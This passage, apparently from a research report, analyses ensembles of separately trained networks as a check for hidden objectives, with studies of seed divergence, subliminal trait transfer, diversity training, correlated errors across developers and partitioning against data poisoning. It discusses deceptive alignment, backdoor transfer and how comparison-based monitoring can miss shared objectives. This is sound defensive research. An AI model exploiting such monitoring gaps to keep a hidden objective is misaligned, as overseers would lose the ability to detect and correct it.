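Dall'Antonia and colleagues trained GFlowNets on a 31-by-31 grid with high scores in several places. The networks started at the centre and took 30 steps. They learned the nearby high-scoring areas and missed the distant ones. On one layout, the error averaged 0.0018 across six seeds, with a standard deviation about 1% of that, and the variation was similarly small on two other layouts. Similar errors don't prove that every seed missed the same squares, but all the seeds had the same difficulty reaching distant areas, so comparing the six networks would probably have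 revealed almost nothing.

Their other task, designing peptides (short chains of amino acids) that might kill microbes, gave a very different result. In one setting, five seeds found about 70,000 distinct promising peptides on average, with a standard deviation of about 105,000. Comparing seeds here could have revealed many peptides that one found and another missed. However, the number of peptides found does not show how often each network would propose them, so it is a better measure of missed modes than of disagreement between distributions.

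Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of GFlowNets*, tested groups of up to 64 networks on a simulated plant-breeding task with 1,024 best designs. Together, 64 independent networks found 31% of these designs. Networks that divided up the possibilities and exchanged examples found 39%, and networks that averaged their training updates found 20%. On the grid tasks, Younis and colleagues observed that independent networks soon stopped improving because they kept rediscovering the same modes.

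Part of the shortfall in large groups may come from shorter training. Younis and colleagues fixed the total number of attempts at 262 million, so each network in a group of 64 made about 4 million, compared with 131 million for each network in a pair. The shortfall also depends on the training loss. With a different loss on one grid task, pairs of independent networks found 91 million modes and groups of 64 still found 82 million.

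Dividing the possibilities among several networks improves coverage but makes the networks unsuitable for checking one another. In a test with four such networks, each covered a different set of modes, and only their weighted combination matched the target distribution. A theory missing from one network would be evidence of how the possibilities were divided, not of a fault in that network.

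## Where in training should the networks part, and what does it cost?

Developers usually build a language model in stages. Pretraining on a broad collection of text takes most of the computation, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then adapt the model to its job. The members of an ensemble can split at the start of training or at any later stage. After this branch point they no longer share weights, but each starts with whatever the shared training produced, including any hidden objective. Members must therefore split before the stage that a developer suspects of producing the objective.

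Suppose a pretraining run produces a hidden objective 1% of the time, and a fine-tuning run independently does so another 1% of the time. If five members share one pretrained network, all five have a hidden objective with probability

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01⁵ ≈ 1%

If all members start from the same pretrained network, fine-tuning 500 of them instead of five still leaves a 1% chance that every member has a hidden objective. If the developer pretrains every member separately, each has a hidden objective with probability 1.99%, and all five do with probability 0.0199⁵, or about three in a billion. Separate pretraining gives this much protection only against objectives that arise by accident in individual runs, and none against an objective that the data favour in every run.

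| Where members part | What they share | Accidents that comparison can expose |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, with new weights and data order | Design, data and loss | Those at any stage |
| At the start, with a new data order only | Also the starting weights | Those that depend on the order of examples or on later stages |
| After pretraining | Also the pretrained network | Those in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning |
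| After fine-tuning | Also the fine-tuned network | Those in reinforcement learning |

LawZero's essay traced goal-directed behaviour in present models to imitation of human text and to reinforcement learning. Networks that share their training until just before reinforcement learning could differ in goals that arise from rewards, but they would share any goal that arose from imitation. A predictor in the Scientist AI design receives no reward for the effects of its answers, so its main training is the suspected source of any hidden goal, and the networks being compared have to be trained separately from the start.

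### How early does training settle the outcome?

A developer might hope to share the first part of training and still get very different networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested how long two copies of an image classifier can share their training before they are bound to end up in the same place. They trained a network for k steps, copied it, and finished training each copy with its own order of examples and its own random alterations of the images. They then blended the weights of the two finished networks:

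W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

Frankle and colleagues measured the error of the blend for values of α between 0 and 1. Instability is the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two finished networks. If the networks have errors of 8% and 10% and the worst blend has an error of 60%, the instability is 51 percentage points. They counted the networks as linearly connected, meaning that no barrier of high error separates them, if the instability was below two points.

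| Network | Training images | Share of training after which copies end up connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When copies parted at the very start, the worst blends of their weights did no better than guessing for every network except LeNet, even though the copies had identical starting weights. A different data order was enough to separate them at that point, but not later in training. According to *Model Merging* (2026), linearly connected networks with the same starting weights share the same winning lottery ticket, the small subnetwork that could have reached full accuracy alone. If a harmful structure depends on that ticket, copies that part late will probably all have it.

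But linear connection is defined by average error, so two connected networks could still differ on a few questions that decide whether a harmful action goes ahead. A new training stage can also send networks into different basins. The 100 BERT networks shared all their pretraining, but fine-tuning led some into a basin where networks use grammar and others into one where they use the shortcut.

Language models also seem to diverge early. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with different starting weights and data order. They measured how often the runs agreed on multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's kappa:

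κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 of 143,000. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, the networks went from agreeing on 78% of questions to 63%. Agreement was probably high at first because the networks had learned so little, since language models early in training rely mostly on how common each word is. Overall accuracy remained similar across seeds despite the divergence, except in two unstable runs of the largest model.

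### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) directly compared early and late branch points in reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The pretraining seed determined both the starting weights and which sample of the text each network saw, because no run was long enough to cover all of it.

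The 25 reward models in each group had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Eisenstein and colleagues then had a language model write several summaries of a post and recorded which one each reward model ranked highest. This is how often two reward models chose the same summary out of 16:

| Size of reward model | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
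|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | 70% | 45% |
| 770 million weights | 65% | 39% |
| 3 billion weights | 57% | 40% |

Random choices would match 6% of the time. At every size, reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more often than those sharing one. The gap was about 25 points at the two smaller sizes and 17 at the largest, but three sizes are too few to show whether it would shrink further in today's much larger models.

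The extra variety also improved the ensemble's choices. When the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, a single model's choice beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models that shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from separate pretraining runs raised it to 90.0%. An even larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the other models' faults.

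Separate pretraining did not remove those faults. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the reward models to train language models, the language models learned to exploit errors in the scores. Summaries grew to about twice their original length because all the reward models gave long summaries higher scores. In another task, training for factual accuracy led to short summaries with few numbers, and the pretraining seed made little difference. A third quirk varied more between reward models. An assistant trained against any one of three of the five reward models, or against the average of all five, wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Averaging the scores therefore kept the quirk, but comparing the five assistants might have revealed it.

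Eisenstein and colleagues crossed five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds, a design that could also help locate the source of a hidden objective. If all five networks from one pretraining run give the same odd answers, the cause probably lies in that run. If the networks that give odd answers are scattered across pretraining runs, fine-tuning is the more likely source.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) provides a statistical method for comparing independently trained networks. The researchers pretrained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data order, to separate the effects of its design from the accidents of a single run. Their method repeatedly draws a random sample of the 25 networks and a separate random sample of the test questions, each with replacement, and recalculates the result. This shows how much the result depends on which networks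 and questions were used. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the replicas, but it beat all 25 on one task and did worse than all 25 on another. Slight differences in the training set-up may explain this. If so, a suspect network could also differ from its replicas because they were trained slightly differently, rather than because it has a hidden objective.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

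Networks with a common origin can also influence one another after they part. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait from its output and fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on what remained. The student then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found that it worked mainly when the teacher and the student had the same starting weights.

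A simplified version of their mathematical explanation uses small changes to the weights. Let both networks start with weights w, and let the teacher's trait shift its weights by δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then change by about Jδ, where J is the matrix that relates small changes in weights to changes in outputs. If the student takes one small training step of size η to match the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

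ηJᵀJδ

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the dot product with the teacher's own shift:

δ · ηJᵀJδ = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0

The step never points away from the teacher's shift, whether the inputs concern owls or numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix J, so this guarantee doesn't hold.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a single direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. Removing this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers removed nearly all of the effect. Blank and colleagues argue that traits don't pass between different models because each model represents the same concept with a different direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic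 Distillation* (2026) likewise concludes that shared starting weights are necessary.

The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used low-rank adapters, small trainable additions to a network whose original weights stay fixed. The effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that preceded each question. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions matched those used in training, and in 12.9% without them. Before training, it mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

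The latest experiments contradict both limits. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect in a model with 160 million weights even when they trained all the weights. They also found it, though usually much weaker, between models with different starting weights, data and designs. The table gives their results for versions of that model trained on the teacher's numbers. A run counts as a transfer if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

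| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing starting weights mattered more here than sharing data order. In a second family of models, changing the collection of training text reduced the effect at least as much as changing the starting weights. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, traits passed between different models with no consistent advantage for pairs from the same model. Tang and colleagues mostly studied small models and preferences for animals, so their results don't show that a complex objective would pass between independently trained networks. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that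 learned capabilities and backdoors can pass between models, but it studies a teacher and a student derived from the same model.

Members of an ensemble should not train on one another's outputs, even if the outputs look harmless. In the Scientist AI design, predictors learn largely from examples that a theory generator supplies. If one generator supplies all five predictors, any trait it has could spread to every predictor, even though their seeds differ. Using a separate generator for each predictor would keep traits from spreading this way.

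Tang and colleagues also found that some published models with supposedly different starting weights had the same ones, so they had to train replacements. A developer can avoid this mistake by comparing the networks' weights before the first training step.

### The cost of training

Suppose K members share a fraction f of their training and complete the rest separately. The total cost, in units of one full training run, is

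f + K(1 − f)

| Shared fraction f | Cost of 5 members | Cost of 10 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Sharing only the earliest steps is a poor compromise. Five copies of ResNet-20 that split after 3% of training would take the computation of 4.88 full runs instead of 5, yet they would probably all end up in one connected region. Splitting late saves a lot of computation because the networks train separately for so little time.

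Each BERT pretraining run by Sellam and colleagues took about 1,728 chip-hours, or 4.5 days on 16 specialised chips. They estimate that the fine-tuning experiments on each network took another 216 chip-hours. These experiments included at least 160 runs, so one run took little more than a chip-hour. Pretraining and fine-tuning five networks separately would therefore take about 8,650 chip-hours, while pretraining one network and fine-tuning it five times would take about 1,735. This helps to explain why so many experiments on seeds vary only the last stage of training.

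A developer can also branch twice. With P pretraining runs and K networks in total, this takes as much compute as Pf + K(1 − f) full training runs, where f is the fraction of a full run's compute spent before the second branch. At f = 0.99, a five-by-five grid like Eisenstein and colleagues' would take 5.2 runs' worth of compute, compared with 5 for five fully separate networks. The other 20 networks help to show which stage produced a difference.

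Another option is to make the extra members smaller. Training one full-size network and four others that each need a tenth of the compute would take as much compute as 1.4 full-size runs. That is the same as for five full-size members with f = 0.9, but the networks would share no training. The small members would make more honest mistakes, and on difficult questions they might disagree with the large one only because they had learned less. They might also be less likely to have the same objective as the large one. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, consistent misalignment appeared only in models with more than 200 billion weights.

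The developer could instead spend the whole budget on one larger network. Abe and colleagues found that such a network can match an ensemble's accuracy, but the developer would have no second network to compare it with.

### The cost of answering questions

Every member has to answer each question that the operator wants to compare, so consulting all five multiplies the cost of answering by five. Let r be the computation that one network spends on answers over its lifetime, divided by the cost of training it. A single network costs 1 + r in total, and an ensemble costs

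f + K(1 − f) + Kr

If the networks are in heavy use and r = 10, a single network takes 11 units. Five networks take 51.4 units if they share 90% of their training and 55 if they share none. Separate pretraining adds only 7% to the total because most of the total comes from running all five networks.

The operator can save most of this by running one member on every question and the others on a sample. If the sample contains a fraction s of the questions, the cost of answering falls from Kr to

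r[1 + s(K − 1)]

With five members and s = 0.05, this is 1.2r. Five fully separate networks would then cost 17 units in total instead of 55.

Random checks work well against faults that recur. If a hidden objective distorts m answers and each answer is checked with probability s, the chance of checking at least one distorted answer is 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ. At s = 0.05, this is about 95% for 60 distorted answers but only 5% for one. Checking a distorted answer helps only if the distortion is large enough to notice and the other networks don't share it.

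The operator should therefore also send every high-stakes question to all members. The operator can't use the main predictor's own risk estimate to decide which questions are high-stakes, because at the water plant the faulty predictor's estimate of 0.02 would have classified the dangerous change as routine. A fixed rule, such as consulting every member before any change to chemical dosing, avoids this problem. For easily reversed actions, the other members could answer later, when computation is cheaper.

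### Cheaper substitutes for separate networks

Several techniques imitate an ensemble with a fraction of the compute. Their designers mostly wanted better estimates of uncertainty, and some variety among answers may be enough for that. But detecting a hidden objective requires members that could have acquired different objectives.

BatchEnsemble trains all members of an ensemble together with one shared set of weights. Each member multiplies the rows and columns of the shared weight matrices by its own numbers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the members share a million weights and each adds only 2,000. A hidden objective in the shared weights would probably affect every member. A member's own numbers could change how strongly it expresses the objective, but that is a weak basis for calling the members' objectives independent.

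Dropout sampling runs a single trained network many times, switching off a different random set of internal units each time. If a hidden objective depended on a few units, switching them off might change some answers, but an objective spread across the network could persist in every run. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that dropout sampling would also miss the errors their ensembles missed, in which every network is wrong in the same direction on unfamiliar inputs.

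Snapshots are copies that a developer saves at different points in one training run. Fort and colleagues found that such copies mostly label images alike. A later copy also keeps any objective an earlier one had, unless training has removed it. Some methods raise the learning rate, the size of the training steps, between snapshots to push the network toward a different solution. Frankle and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that this works. When they restarted the learning-rate schedule after copying two kinds of classifier, the copies became connected just as early. Snapshots are more useful for finding when a change happened. Schreiber and Goldstein used them to find the last step before misalignment became detectable, and a copy from before that step could serve as an honest network for comparison.

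Separate adapters preserve more independence. They leave the pretrained weights W₀ fixed and add the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, which sets the size of the adapter, and α scales the adapter's effect. For a square layer with 4,096 inputs, an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,500 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. Adapters with different seeds could acquire different objectives during fine-tuning, so they are a reasonable choice if fine-tuning is the only stage under suspicion. But they all inherit whatever is in W₀.

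Averaging the weights of several trained networks gives one network that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. This works only if the networks lie in a connected region of low error, since blends of unconnected networks have high error. Successful averaging therefore suggests that the networks were less independent than a comparison requires. The averaged network also gives only one answer, which leaves nothing to compare it with.

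Distillation trains a single network to reproduce the ensemble's answers. If it learns the average of the five water-plant predictions, it will output 0.244, which hides the outlier at 0.02. A developer could instead train it to predict how much the members disagree, and use that prediction to choose which questions go to the full ensemble. This would preserve the original members, but a single network would determine when they are consulted, and it might have learned nothing about disagreement on unfamiliar questions. The distilled network could also acquire a trait from a goal-directed member. Distillation often uses the teacher's full probabilities, which passed traits between different models most consistently in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Having the original members check a random sample of the questions that the distilled network marks as safe would provide some protection.

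## How can training push the networks to differ?

Separately trained networks can differ, but a new random seed may change little about what they learn. A developer who wants more variety can change other parts of training, such as the architecture (the layout of the network's layers) or the loss. Adding a loss term that rewards networks for disagreeing can produce striking differences, but it also makes disagreement much less useful as a sign of a hidden objective.

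### From a new seed to new data

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared a standard image classifier with networks whose training differed from its own to varying degrees. They measured how often exactly one network in a pair labelled an ImageNet photograph correctly. For their main results, they used only networks with 74–78% accuracy so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison.

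| What differs from the standard network | Photographs that exactly one network gets right |
|---|---|
| Seed only | 8.5% |
| Hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) | 8.5–11.3% |
| Architecture | 10.3–14.7% |
| Training objective | 12.5–12.8% |
| Training data, usually with a new objective | 12.5–23% |

Changing the data order while keeping the same starting weights probably ranks last, since Fort and colleagues found that starting weights mattered more than data order.

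The order of the middle rows is less certain because the ranges overlap and only two networks represent a change of objective. The changes also accumulate down the table, because a new architecture usually needs new hyperparameters and a new objective may come with a new architecture. The largest difference, 23%, was for a network called ALIGN, which had learned to match images with captions and had never trained on ImageNet's labels. Its data, objective and way of choosing a label all differed from those of the standard network.

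Even these two networks shared many mistakes. If their errors had been unrelated, exactly one of them would have been right on about 37% of the photographs.

Different data also made networks good at different things. A network trained on captioned images was better at recognising human-made objects, while the standard network was better at recognising natural ones. Such networks can disagree about a photograph of a bird simply because one has learned more about birds.

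For predictors, some of these changes are safer than others. Changing the architecture or learning rate leaves the posterior unchanged, so two perfectly trained predictors should still agree. The same is true of changing the loss, if the new one is a proper scoring rule, such as the squared difference between a predictor's probability and the outcome. Training on separate datasets changes the posterior, so two correct predictors may give different answers.

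### Two cues and two networks

Suppose every labelled photograph of a cow has grass in the background and every labelled photograph of a camel has sand. A network can label them all correctly by looking at the animal or by looking at the background. If the background is easier to learn, networks with different seeds may all rely on it. The two rules would give different labels to a photograph of a cow on sand, but the labelled data contain no such photograph.

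Two methods from 2022 use unlabelled photographs to push networks towards different rules. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT, which trains one network in the usual way and then trains another to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled inputs. With two possible labels, the loss for the new network is

Σ (error on labelled inputs) + α × Σ −ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

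Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to "camel", and α sets the weight of disagreement. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the networks would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities.

Suppose the first network relies on the background and gives a cow on sand a 0.95 probability of being a camel. If the new network also gives 0.95, the chance that the two networks assign different labels is 0.095 and the penalty is 2.35. If it gives 0.05, the chance rises to 0.905 and the penalty falls to 0.10. The new network can keep both parts of the loss low by relying on the animal. Giving wrong labels everywhere would also lower the penalty, but the network would then fail on the labelled photographs.

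Pagliardini and colleagues consider an idealised case in which two cues predict the label equally well. They prove that if the first network uses only one cue and the unlabelled inputs include cases where the cues conflict, the best solution for the new network is to use only the other cue.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed DivDis, which trains several output layers, or heads, on top of one shared network. They point out that simply rewarding opposite answers has a flaw, because a head could use the same cue as another and reverse its answer. DivDis instead pushes the heads' answers to be statistically independent on unlabelled inputs. Its loss is

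Σ (error of each head on labelled inputs) + λ₁ × Σ I(yᵢ, yⱼ) + λ₂ × Σ KL(p(yᵢ) ‖ p(y))

The mutual information I(yᵢ, yⱼ) measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's. The optional last term compares how often a head uses each label with an expected frequency, to keep the head from giving nearly every unlabelled input the same label. The λs set the relative weights of the terms.

Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head uses the animal and another uses the background, knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's, so the mutual information is zero. If both use the background, it is ln 2, or 0.69. It is also 0.69 if one head always reverses the other's answer. But if the unlabelled set contained only cows on sand and camels on grass, the two cues would always give opposite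 answers, so the loss would discourage the heads from using different cues.

After training, a person labels a few inputs, usually 16, on which the DivDis heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head that does best on them.

### What the methods achieved

Both groups of researchers tested their methods on data where an easy cue and the intended cue always matched in training but not in testing. They also used more natural datasets. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two networks or heads, with and without the push to differ.

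| Method and test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| D-BAT: digits whose colour matched their shape in training | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| D-BAT: cars and trucks, each paired with a particular digit in training | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| D-BAT: tumour images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| D-BAT: everyday objects in a new style of image | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| DivDis: water and land birds, always on matching backgrounds in training | 36.0% | 82.4% |

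The bird result covers only the worst-performing group, such as water birds on land. The 36% comes from an ordinary ensemble of two networks, from which Lee and colleagues also picked the better one. Changing the seed evidently did not produce a network that relied mainly on the bird. The result supports the earlier worry that separately trained networks can all learn the same unintended rule, and it shows that training could still produce a network with a different rule.

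The choice of unlabelled data affects the results. The D-BAT figures above come from experiments whose unlabelled inputs resembled the test inputs. When Pagliardini and colleagues used other kinds of image, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0% on cars and trucks and from 93.1% to 88.8% on tumours, but hardly changed on digits. An operator who doesn't know which inputs would reveal a hidden objective may have trouble choosing suitable unlabelled data.

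Another weakness of DivDis is that its heads share most of their weights, so a hidden objective in the shared part could affect all of them. D-BAT trains whole networks, but each new network is trained using the outputs of earlier ones, which makes the networks less independent.

### When encouraging difference harms large networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers with four loss terms that could encourage or discourage disagreement. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks, but it harmed 61% of the ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference to another 29%. An ordinary ensemble of three networks was 71.5% accurate on ImageNet, and the strongest push to disagree reduced this to 70.2%.

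Large classifiers are usually both confident and right. If every member of an ensemble gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, they can only disagree more if at least one becomes less accurate. Small networks make more mistakes and are less confident, so disagreement is more likely to help them. A loss term that rewards disagreement can't target only the inputs the networks would get wrong, because those aren't known in advance. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly labelled most of the inputs where disagreement increased the most.

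This is consistent with the success of DivDis and D-BAT, because Abe and colleagues encouraged disagreement on the labelled training data, where it conflicts directly with giving the right answer. DivDis and D-BAT encourage it on separate inputs, and their largest gains came where the training labels fit either of two rules.

Abe and colleagues also built more than 1,000 ensembles by mixing architectures. When members were equally accurate, mixing helped slightly. But the more accurate the members were, the more alike their predictions became, even when their architectures differed. For accuracy, it was better to choose the strongest networks, even though they would rarely disagree.

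Rare disagreement can also help an operator who wants to detect hidden objectives. At the water plant, the estimate of 0.02 stood out because the other four predictors' estimates were between 0.29 and 0.31. If training the predictors to differ had spread those four estimates between 0.05 and 0.60, the low estimate would not have stood out.

### What forced disagreement does to the evidence

A disagreement is evidence of a hidden objective only if it is more likely when one is present than when none is. Suppose an ordinary ensemble disagrees on a certain kind of question 2% of the time if no member has a hidden objective and 50% of the time if one does. An operator who starts with a 1% suspicion and then sees a disagreement should raise it to

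(0.01 × 0.50) / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 20%

Suppose the developer has trained the members to disagree on these questions, and they disagree 95% of the time without a hidden objective and 97% of the time with one. The same calculation then gives a 1.02% probability of a hidden objective, so the operator learns almost nothing from a disagreement.

Leaving out the exact inputs used in training would not solve the problem. A network that has learned to classify photographs by the animal will disagree with one that uses the background on any new photograph where the animal and background suggest different labels. Abe and colleagues likewise found that ensemble members trained to disagree more on the training data also disagreed more on new data.

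Rewarding predictors for disagreeing also creates errors, because they can then reach the lowest possible loss without all matching the posterior. At the water plant, two such predictors might each adopt a different one of the two theories and return 0.02 and 0.72 instead of the correct 0.30. Their average, 0.37, is also wrong. The 0.02 estimate is the same as the one that first raised suspicion of a hidden objective, but here the loss produced it.

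Forcing members to disagree doesn't show which of them is right, which limits its use against an objective that they all share. If five predictors all put the risk of a dangerous action at 0.02, a penalty for agreement could push one of them to give a much higher estimate. But the penalty would have the same effect if the action were safe and 0.02 were correct, so someone would still have to find out which answer was right, as the person who labels images for DivDis does. The penalty also acts only on the inputs that the developer supplies, so members could disagree about those and still share an objective that affects other questions.

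Pagliardini and colleagues describe another way the method can fail. If distinguishing labelled from unlabelled inputs is easier than learning a new cue, the new network can use the old cue on both and reverse its answer when an input looks unlabelled. The training then directly rewards the network for behaving normally on inputs that resemble its labelled data and differently elsewhere, which is the pattern that makes deceptive alignment hard to detect.

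A developer can still use these methods to find questions that the data leave open, as long as a separate ensemble provides the evidence. For example, two networks trained to disagree could show that the labelled photographs don't determine how to label a cow on sand. The operator could then put that question to the networks in the separate ensemble, whose training never rewarded disagreement. If four of them gave similar answers and one did not, the difference would still need an explanation. Developers could also use these methods on theory generators, because variety among proposed theories is desirable as long as each theory receives the right probability afterwards.

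### Do models from different developers differ enough?

An operator could instead buy models from several developers. This changes the architecture, data, training objective and staff at once, without rewarding disagreement. Measurements of language models suggest that the gain in variety is often modest, though one might expect changing all of these to add more than changing any one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also compared pairs of models by developer. On one collection of tests with 349 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they had the same developer. On another collection with 71 models, the difference was only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more than developer on the 71-model collection, where the paper's regression predicts that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average will choose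 the same answer about 13.5 points more often when both are wrong. An operator who buys the best model from each of several developers may therefore get much less variety than they would expect from different developers.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using CAPA, a measure of agreement that adjusts for accuracy. Two good models often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA replaces the chance agreement in Cohen's kappa with the agreement expected from the models' accuracy.

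Observed agreement is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew an answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement assumes that their mistakes are unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on average, on questions with five options. The expected agreement is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.65

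If the observed agreement is 0.79, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. A CAPA of zero would mean that the models agree no more than expected from their accuracy.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to an unusual architecture might not make models much less similar.

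Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A model from another developer, used as a checker, may therefore approve a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds the same problem among the most capable commercial models. It measured the correlation between models' errors when they chose the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, and only 0.07 between a leading commercial model and an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. On a second dataset, about safety, the Gemini models' errors were about as correlated as those of the open-weight models, so the pattern depends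 partly on the task.

A rough calculation shows what these correlations mean for an operator. The leading models were right about 89% of the time. If two of them are each wrong on 11% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.42, both are wrong on

0.11² + 0.42 × 0.11 × 0.89 ≈ 5.3%

When both models are wrong on a question with only two options, they choose the same wrong answer, so comparing them reveals only about half of each model's mistakes. If the operator instead paired a leading model with a weaker one that is wrong on 25% of questions, and their errors had a correlation of 0.07, the comparison would reveal about two-thirds of the leading model's mistakes. But the pair would disagree on 29% of questions instead of 11%, and the weaker model would be wrong in most of those disagreements.

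Shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging. If n answers have errors with the same variance and a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent answers:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers from different models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. Repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 of them would be worth only 1.1. Using different models therefore helped, but models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. Some of the correlation came from questions with extremely large or small answers. The correlation between models' average errors on each question fell from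 0.83 to about 0.65 under measures less sensitive to those extremes.

Models can be confident in the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found this in a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. However, one comparison included only 12 questions that both models got wrong, and the excess of matching answers was not statistically significant. The answer key may also have been wrong for at least one of the shared mistakes.

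None of these studies tests for hidden objectives. They measure gaps in knowledge and reasoning, which models might share even if their goals differed. Comparing models from different developers should still help detect an objective that comes from one company's reward scheme or from a quirk in its training data. It helps less with an objective that comes from human text, since most developers train on similar text. It also makes disagreement weaker evidence of a fault, because models trained on different data can reasonably reach different probabilities.

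Models from different developers may also share an origin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Before relying on two models to check each other, an operator can give both a set of questions with known answers and check how often they give the same wrong answer.

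## Can training on separate data limit what any one source can cause?

Models from different developers train on partly different data, but an operator can't control how much they share. A developer can control this by splitting one dataset into parts and training each network on a different part. Each document then influences only one network, so a handful of documents can't change most of the ensemble. Researchers designed this method to resist data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples to change a network's behaviour. It works equally well when such examples enter the data by accident.

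### At most two votes per document

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe the method for networks that classify images:

1. Assign every training example to one of k parts by a fixed rule that depends on that example alone. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder.
2. Train one network on each part.
3. Ask all k networks the same question and return the most common answer.

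If the rule for assigning examples to parts depended on their positions in a list, inserting one example at the top could move every other example to a different part. Training must also be repeatable, so that a network changes only if its part of the data changes. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each part into a fixed order and fix each network's random seed. They use a different seed for each part, which makes the networks' answers less alike.

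Suppose 51 predictors vote on whether a change to the water plant's chemical dosing is too risky, and 38 vote yes and 13 vote no. Adding or removing one document changes one part, and so at most one network. In the worst case, that network switches from yes to no, which takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the rival. The margin of 25 falls by two. After 12 such changes the vote is 26 to 25 and yes still wins, but a thirteenth could reverse the result. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the answer therefore survives any

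r = (n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down,

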